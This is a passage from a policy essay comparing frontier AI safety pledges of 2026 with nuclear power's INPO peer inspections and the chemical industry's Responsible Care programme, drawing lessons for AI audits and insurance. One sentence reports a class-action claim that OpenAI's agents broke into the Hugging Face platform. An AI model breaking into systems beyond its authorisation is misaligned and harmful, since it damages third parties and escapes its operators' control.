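News reports differ on the legal status of these deadlines. LaCasse calls them "binding" in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but acknowledges that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing them. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the underlying accord "nonbinding" and suggests that the meeting "adds heft" to it. The second description fits the facts better, because the task force has made a broken promise easier to notice but has not said what consequences would follow.

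In the worked example in the first section, a firm saved 10 units by skipping a safeguard. If everyone can see that a company has no auditor, the chance of detection is close to 1. But if the embarrassment of being caught does only 5 units of harm, the company still gains 5 by skipping the audit. Hiring an auditor costs these companies very little compared with their revenue, so they will probably do it. Following the auditor's advice will be harder when it means delaying a profitable model, because skipping that safeguard would save far more than 10 units.

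### Is a moral obligation enough?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Calling the obligation moral concedes that it is not legal, and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Trump justified relying on the companies by telling reporters that frontier models are very complex and very hard for someone from outside to get into.

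He has a point that models are hard to understand, but that is a better reason to pay more evaluators and give them fuller access than to trust a model's maker. The accord itself calls for each company to hire an external assessor.

Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. This matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which in principle might include a company that advertised its participation in the accord and then ignored it. The agencies he named are better suited to pursuing criminals and spies than to checking whether a developer has kept its commitments.

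The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and would not be the only thing they ever did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models, also called it a start. But David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu reads as treating the work as finished. The December deadlines give some support to the view that the accord was a first step. Within ten weeks, the one-page accord had gone from having no dates to having five, and the government had set up a group to follow up on it.

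The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that generally favours light regulation, offered qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but adds that other questions about governing these systems remain unanswered.

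Critics want courts and legislators to hold developers accountable. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers were the only way to reduce the harm to Americans. He objects that developers make the unsafe decisions while the public suffers the harm. Liability would make developers compensate the victims of an accident, whether or not they had signed any commitment. Having an auditor report to the company's own board does not change who pays.

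Some of that pressure already exists. Plaintiffs in a class-action suit accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of the financial risk from "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and from uncertainty about which laws apply. But a suit usually comes after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove which of several laboratories' decisions caused it. For the gravest risks, such as a biological attack, no developer could pay for the damage. Inspections are therefore still needed before harm occurs, and the accord only begins to provide them.

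In September, new federal law seemed unlikely any time soon. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and the President as opposed to legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fast-moving technology had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. The outlook had shifted somewhat by December. Democrats were about to take control of the new Congress, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had written an open letter asking it for immediate legislation and a standalone AI regulator. A credible threat of legislation could do more for the accord than the President's moral language, because it would give companies a reason to show that their own arrangements work.

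### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, came from Britain, but the British government did not draft it. In September 2026, King Charles invited AI industry leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could support common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran further confidential talks and published the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Officials and academics also contributed, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in Ghana's The New Statesman.

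The pledge contains ten principles. Reported signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft had stayed out of the White House accord. Early reports do not name Meta or xAI. The companies say they will build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. Under the pledge, people should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity, prudence and the environment.

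The principles add very little as a way to verify safety. No evaluator could test whether a model is "honest by design" without first defining the phrase, and the companies have not named anyone to define it. LaCasse finds it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation has said they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A British monarch has no power to enforce them.

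The Dumfries House Principles may be useful in giving governments and companies from different countries a common vocabulary. Days before their launch, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for countries to cooperate on governing AI, and broad principles are easier to agree on than audits. But the Seoul signatories had accepted more demanding commitments two and a half years earlier, including a deadline for publishing their plans and a promise to stop if they could not control the danger. A company that has kept neither of those promises could sign the Dumfries House Principles without changing its practices.

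## Nuclear power operators and their mutual inspections

None of those pledges allows one company to inspect another. American nuclear power companies have inspected one another since the early 1980s through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and direct. They have taken self-regulation further than most industries. INPO grades every commercial nuclear plant in the country, and a plant's grade affects what its owner pays for insurance.

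### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. According to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, utilities cancelled 100 planned plants afterwards. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand contributed to the cancellations, but the accident had shown owners that one company's mistake could hurt them all.

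The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards. It also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. The utilities founded INPO two months after receiving that advice.

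Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes an industry in which each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" until the Three Mile Island accident. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on each other after the accident, when a well-run company could lose its reactors because of an error at another company's plant. They were also tied financially, because the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damages exceed the insurance held by the plant concerned. Devanney, a commentator who prefers INPO's inspectors to the government's, argues that the accident made the owners realise they were insuring one another.

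Every organisation with a licence to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO now has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million a year, more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. It matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

### From the plant to the chief executives' meeting

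The oil spill commission described a typical inspection as it worked in 2011. Of the roughly 20 people on the team, a third worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week writing up its findings. Sometimes it spent another week going through them with INPO's president. INPO inspected each site every two years.

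On site, inspectors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, if the timing allows, observe a start-up or shutdown. They also examine maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant deals with its own mistakes. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its standards often go beyond the law, so an inspector may criticise a manager for tolerating sloppy work even if the plant has broken no rule.

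INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president privately tells the utilities' chief executives, as a group, the grade of every site. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

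INPO has since changed its routine. It describes the new one in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. Full reviews by roughly 18 to 25 experts now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four, which grows if the plant's performance warrants it. Between visits, INPO's analysts monitor data from every plant. The smaller visits free inspectors to concentrate on weak plants, but also give them fewer chances to notice when a plant with a good record has begun to decline in ways the data do not capture.

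INPO restricts who may see the results:

| Recipient | What they see |
|---|---|
| The plant's managers and chief executive | The full report and the grade |
| Chief executives of other utilities | The grade of every site |
| Other plants | Useful lessons, with the site's name removed |
| The industry's insurer | Evaluation reports and other data |
| The NRC | Operating data, general trends and warnings of serious problems |
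| The public | Neither the report nor the grade |

### Why plants act on the findings

Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives, who know that a badly run plant threatens their own business. They may offer to lend staff to the company that runs the plant, and that company's chief executive has to face them again the following year.

Plant owners also have a financial reason to do well in inspections, because their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), charges lower premiums for sites with better INPO grades. NEIL is a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it and share its losses. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), it underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. It covers plant damage, decontamination and lost power production.

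NEIL also expects its policyholders to be active members of INPO. No utility had ever tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have to show how it would obtain equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission thought NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing the utility's cover. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so the utility could not choose to keep operating without it. In terms of the earlier deterrence example, INPO's inspections raise the chance of detection and NEIL raises the resulting loss.

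INPO can take a complaint to a company's board of directors and, if that fails, suspend the company's membership. The NRC can go further and close a plant. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it first tells the utility to report it. If the utility does not, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of these pressures came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long history of the case for the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

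In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the company's chief executive. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and visited him privately that April. By October 1986, the plant had improved enough to earn a 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down because of reports that its operators had been sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's management, without success.

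The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown of Peach Bottom, but Pate's letter points to the whistleblowers. The commission also states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. Peach Bottom's first 5 did not trigger one. The plant received that grade about fifteen months before the NRC acted.

INPO had more influence over what followed. It convened industry experts to advise on the plant's recovery, but Philadelphia Electric sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting these experts, and laid most of the blame on staff at the plant. In September 1987, INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again. That December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted. Witnesses had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

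In his letter, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while no one at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, which put the same criticism in front of those with power over the company. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that senior management was responsible. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

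The case earned INPO a reputation for toughness, but INPO prevailed only after the NRC had closed the plant and Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. In the two years before the shutdown, while the plant could still earn money, INPO's private warnings had led to only a slight improvement.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Rees considers INPO a success and credits what he calls communitarian regulation, in which operators hold one another to a shared sense of professional duty. According to the oil spill commission, the industry had cut its "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level by 2011, and plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams. By the end of 2024, the median plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output, though scrams had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. In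 its own assessments, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of INPO's effectiveness than it seems. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, by Wallace's count, and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one-in-twelve chance of falling in the first 400 reactor-years. Utilities also founded INPO in response to the accident, so any before-and-after comparison was bound to look favourable. Scrams and radiation doses are more informative because they are common enough to count.

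INPO's contribution to the improvement is harder to measure because every American plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also responded to Three Mile Island with more inspections and more detailed reporting requirements, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell. Meanwhile, utilities redesigned control rooms, improved training and gained experience.

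Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Jeff Place, an INPO executive, as saying that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. It also cites 1998 research from MIT that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The same reforms therefore made plants both safer and more profitable, which helps explain why executives put up with such intrusive inspections.

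Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, judge that American nuclear power appeared to have a better recent safety record than American finance. Their comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to INPO, because nuclear plants also have a regulator, the NRC, that can close them. INPO probably helped, given how much its inspectors found at Peach Bottom and how widely it shares lessons among plants. But there is much stronger evidence that INPO, NEIL and the NRC together improve safety than that INPO does so alone.

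### Davis-Besse and the secrecy of reports

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had continued for years while INPO and the NRC were both inspecting the plant, and deposits had been visible during earlier refuelling shutdowns.

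INPO responded in 2003 with special visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion, and later expanded the programme to cover other forms of decay in reactor materials. INPO is good at spreading a lesson once an accident or near miss has made it obvious, but Davis-Besse shows that even experienced inspectors can overlook a danger that the whole industry has underestimated.

The public can do little to judge how well INPO inspects, because its reports are secret. Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaigning group, tried to obtain some reports that INPO had shared with the NRC. The NRC (1982) identified them as reports on significant events and operating experience, which are less sensitive than a plant's grade. The agency refused to release them in 1984, and the group sued. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises the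 court's rule that the government may withhold commercial information that a company gives it voluntarily and would not normally publish.

INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that employees speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to keep what they hear private and use it constructively. This is a serious argument, since plant staff often know about a problem long before it appears in any data. But secrecy also protects lenient inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting plants with too little rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

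The NRC's published assessments partly make up for INPO's secrecy. People who cannot see Peach Bottom's INPO grade can still look up the NRC's assessment of the plant. If AI developers copied INPO's secrecy and had no public regulator, outsiders would have only the developers' word that the inspections were working.

### Inspections across borders

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed that an accident in one country could turn people against reactors in another. Three years later, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to WANO's *our history*, the association has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Its reviews work much like INPO's. A team of experienced engineers, some from abroad, compares a plant with a common set of criteria.

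INPO runs the Atlanta centre, whose members include companies from Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as two from China. Political rivals can evidently accept one another's engineers in a sensitive industry when they fear the same kind of accident. However, INPO says in the NRC's national report that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO.

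WANO also has less power over its members than INPO. The utilities that own American plants all have the same regulator and buy their property insurance from the same mutual, but no single regulator or insurer covers all of WANO's members. Members in the Atlanta region outside the United States follow INPO's policy for dealing with weak plants voluntarily.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's reviews had focused much more on how well people ran their plants than on whether a plant could survive a wave higher than its designers had allowed for. After the accident, WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency preparedness and the handling of severe accidents. Peer inspectors have great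 expertise, but they usually share the assumptions of the people they inspect.

Fukushima also confirmed that operators depend on one another across borders, since an accident in one country can lead to reactors closing in another. Camacho notes that it halted a nuclear revival that many had expected in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power.

### Could AI developers copy the arrangement?

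Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, on subjects from arms races to domestic safety rules. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, is harder to detect than nuclear material, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

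Cristian Trout applies the insurance part of the nuclear model to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He has a professional interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but he states that the company did not fund the research.

Trout starts from moral hazard, the standard worry that a company has less reason to avoid losses once an insurer covers them. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers can punish a maker of faulty products by buying elsewhere, but the market does much less to discourage rare disasters that hurt strangers.

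Several of the conditions that helped INPO also hold for AI. There are even fewer frontier developers than INPO's 22 members, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. The developers share a reputation, and Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage them all. The industry also employs many of the people best able to inspect it, at salaries that governments struggle to match.

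The most obvious difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories and lost nothing by teaching one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets in two weeks inside a laboratory. The oil spill commission reported a similar concern that offshore drilling companies might not want inspectors to see their technology. INPO has kept its members' cooperation even though some utilities now compete, but few of them compete as intensely as AI developers do. An AI version of INPO would probably need more permanent inspectors and far fewer on loan from member companies.

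AI safety also lacks agreed measures. INPO can track emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures, and has decades of data on what tends to precede an accident. Without an equivalent for AI, a grade of 2 for one developer and 3 for another might reflect little more than the inspectors' opinions. Reactors also change slowly enough for a visit every two years to make sense, whereas an AI developer may release several models in that time.

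An AI insurer would need to cover harm to outsiders, which is much harder to price than damage to its members' own property. NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants, but its premiums still encourage public safety because an accident that releases a lot of radiation will usually wreck the reactor too. An AI model, however, could help someone carry out a biological attack without damaging any of the developer's property.

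Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by a few major AI developers, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Competing insurers can underprice a risk to win customers, and may fail to coordinate on safety requirements. A mutual's members would pay for one another's disasters, which gives each of them a reason to insist that the others take care. They could still agree to keep the requirements low, especially if they all thought a disaster unlikely, and Trout sees overconfidence as a problem in the industry.

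He does not expect developers to set up such a mutual unprompted, so he wants the government to require insurance against catastrophes. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer insured this way has not submitted to anyone else's judgement. The nuclear case supports a mandate, since NEIL has so much influence over utilities partly because the law requires them to be insured.

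Trout considers the objection that insurance could crowd out government regulation. Recent events in nuclear power make that objection harder to dismiss. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended plans to reduce the agency's inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is extremely robust. The plans also respond to an executive order that requires the NRC to "reduce unnecessary burdens". If the agency reduces its oversight too much, INPO will lose some of the backing that made its criticism effective at Peach Bottom.

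New companies are hesitating to join INPO. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Many of these companies are start-ups with no reactors in operation, so they have less to lose from damage to the industry's reputation than a utility that owns ten reactors. A voluntary mutual for AI would have trouble recruiting start-ups for the same reason.

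## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies also began to regulate themselves after a disaster, but for about 15 years their programme, Responsible Care, had no inspectors like INPO's and relied on each company to report its own progress. American law required chemical plants to publish their toxic emissions whether or not their owners took part in the programme. Economists could therefore check members' conduct against figures the industry association did not control, which is rarely possible with self-regulation.

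### From Bhopal to six codes

On 3 December 1984, a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman called it an issue for the whole industry, and insurers agreed. A broker quoted in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anyone who handled chemicals. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

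The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. The programme later spread to about 60 countries.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required certain procedures and staff but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

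Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". However, chief executives of leading firms put pressure on laggards at regional meetings.

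### Who joined

Comparing members' pollution with non-members' can be a badly misleading way to judge whether the programme works. If companies with old, dirty plants join because they need the good publicity, while companies with modern plants see no reason to, members will pollute more than non-members on the day the programme starts, before it has had any effect. This selection problem affects research on any voluntary scheme.

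King and Lenox found that, in 1990, companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. So were larger companies, those in dirtier branches of the industry, those that concentrated on chemicals, and those with well-known names. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which names they recognised. They found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

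Selection can also distort comparisons of how fast companies improve, in either direction. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join to learn from others, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. If companies that already plan to cut pollution join for the credit, the programme looks more effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for company size and type of product, but not for differences they can't measure, such as managers' private plans.

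### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

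Responsible Care members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions, but the programme does not seem to have caused them. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

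King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, to remove any fixed differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. Members still appeared to improve more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were. Their results do not support the claim that the programme reduced pollution, but are too uncertain to establish that it did harm.

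Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of progress.

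The researchers used instrumental variables to address selection. An instrument makes a company more likely to join but does not affect the result in any other way. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company such as Dow that faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because the company has to spend that money anyway, joining costs it less, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners had no such push to join. For companies with a single plant, the researchers relied partly on whether the owner had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

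The method fails if the instrument affects pollution in some other way. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey teach their methods to colleagues in Louisiana, the Louisiana plant will improve whether or not Dow joins. The draft reports statistical tests that found no such fault, although no test can prove an instrument valid. The 15.9% figure is also fragile, because the estimate changed between versions. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found no significant average effect, and its main range ran from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction is a very small improvement for a programme with a whole code on preventing pollution.

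### Fewer accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The estimated reduction was 85.9% for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the codes.

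Selection matters even more here, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a talk on the same research, give the recorded rates of accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
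| Members if they had not joined, main estimate | 4.31 |
| Members if they had not joined, matching estimate | About 2.25 |

The main estimate uses another instrument, the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies had to install equipment to reduce these pollutants anyway, so joining a programme that promised cleaner air cost them little extra. This equipment burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, and does not prevent accidents such as a worker falling or a tank overheating. Separate agencies also regulate air pollution and workplace safety. The estimate would still exaggerate the programme's benefit if companies under pressure from one agency became more careful about everything.

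The result should also be treated with caution because it was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers prefer, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The main estimate also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. That is a very large gap, even though members' plants were larger and more hazardous. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that are similar in the recorded data, and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Adding this to the recorded rate gives the last figure in the table and implies a fall of a little under a third. Matching cannot allow for differences that the data do not record, but its estimate is easier to believe, and even that reduction would have avoided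 losses of about $180 million a year.

Responsible Care's codes covered both accidents and pollution, but company self-interest supported only the safety code, so a programme like this could plausibly reduce accidents while doing nothing for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents is often cheap and benefits the company directly. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and face other chief executives pays more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and many of the chemicals on the public register were legal to release, so a company might save nothing by cutting them.

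### Outside certification

The association added a peer review in 1996, but it was voluntary and did not look at how much a plant emitted. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. In a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that it did so because laws had come to cover 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, and because outsiders had lost confidence in the programme. Academic criticism seems to have contributed too. Andrew King writes in an article for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

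Certification began in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and repeat them every three years. Auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its plants. They checked whether the company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants over the same period. This controls for lasting differences between the two groups and for industry-wide events such as a recession, but not for other events that affected only members around 2005. They also used instrumental variables to account for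 companies' choice to belong. Their draft, which used a somewhat different sample, found hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed longer to work.

Accidents did not clearly fall either. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents. However, serious accidents are rare, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect.

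Outside checks may still be useful despite these findings. The auditors judged management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing unambitious goals. Vidovic and colleagues also cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others. But companies chose to adopt that standard, while Responsible Care required certification of all its members, including those that did not want to change. An AI body that made audits compulsory would be closer to Responsible Care.

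### Protecting the industry's reputation

Responsible Care did more for the chemical industry's reputation than for its emissions. Barnett and King studied 735 companies and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. After each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other chemical companies departed over five days from their usual relationship with the market.

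Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, they lost about 1.1%, roughly what the company responsible for an accident typically lost. After 1989, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King found no sign that investors had simply forgotten Bhopal over time.

The improvement came about because accidents at members' plants no longer hurt other companies as much. Members and non-members gained equally, so companies could benefit without joining. Barnett and King think communication was the likely cause. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond to emergencies. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears. The study did not measure these efforts directly,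 so this explanation is an inference.

Investors may have been right to be calmer if members were having fewer accidents. But over much of the same period, members' pollution was no better than that of comparable companies and may have been worse. The drop in share-price losses did not require better conduct on pollution, so it was not proof of good conduct.

Government inspectors may have made a similar mistake. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, because inspectors also visit for other reasons, such as a plant's recent performance. Planned visits matter because they can find problems that nobody has reported.

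### Self-reporting by AI developers

An AI body that relied on signed reports from its members would probably help most where carelessness hurts the developer itself. A chief executive who has to sign a yearly statement on the security of model weights may well ask harder questions about that security, since a theft would give a rival the company's most valuable asset. Evidence from the chemical industry gives much less reason to expect such a report to make a company delay a profitable model that might help someone build a weapon, because delay, like cutting emissions, is expensive and mostly benefits other people.

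Certification would need to cover results as well as procedures. The auditors in the September 2026 White House accord check only whether controls work as intended, so they could end up in the same position as those who certified chemical companies. The accord's auditors would learn more by attacking the safeguards themselves and recording how many attacks succeed.

Outsiders discovered the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law made members and non-members report the same emissions to a public register. Frontier AI has no comparable register of test results and failures. Even with one, researchers could not repeat these studies, because 1,500 chemical companies were barely enough for a statistical comparison and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Evidence that an AI industry body works would have to come mostly from inspecting each developer directly. A government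 that inspected members less often, as American agencies did with chemical plants, would therefore give up its best way of finding out whether the body works.

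## FINRA and the self-regulation of American brokers

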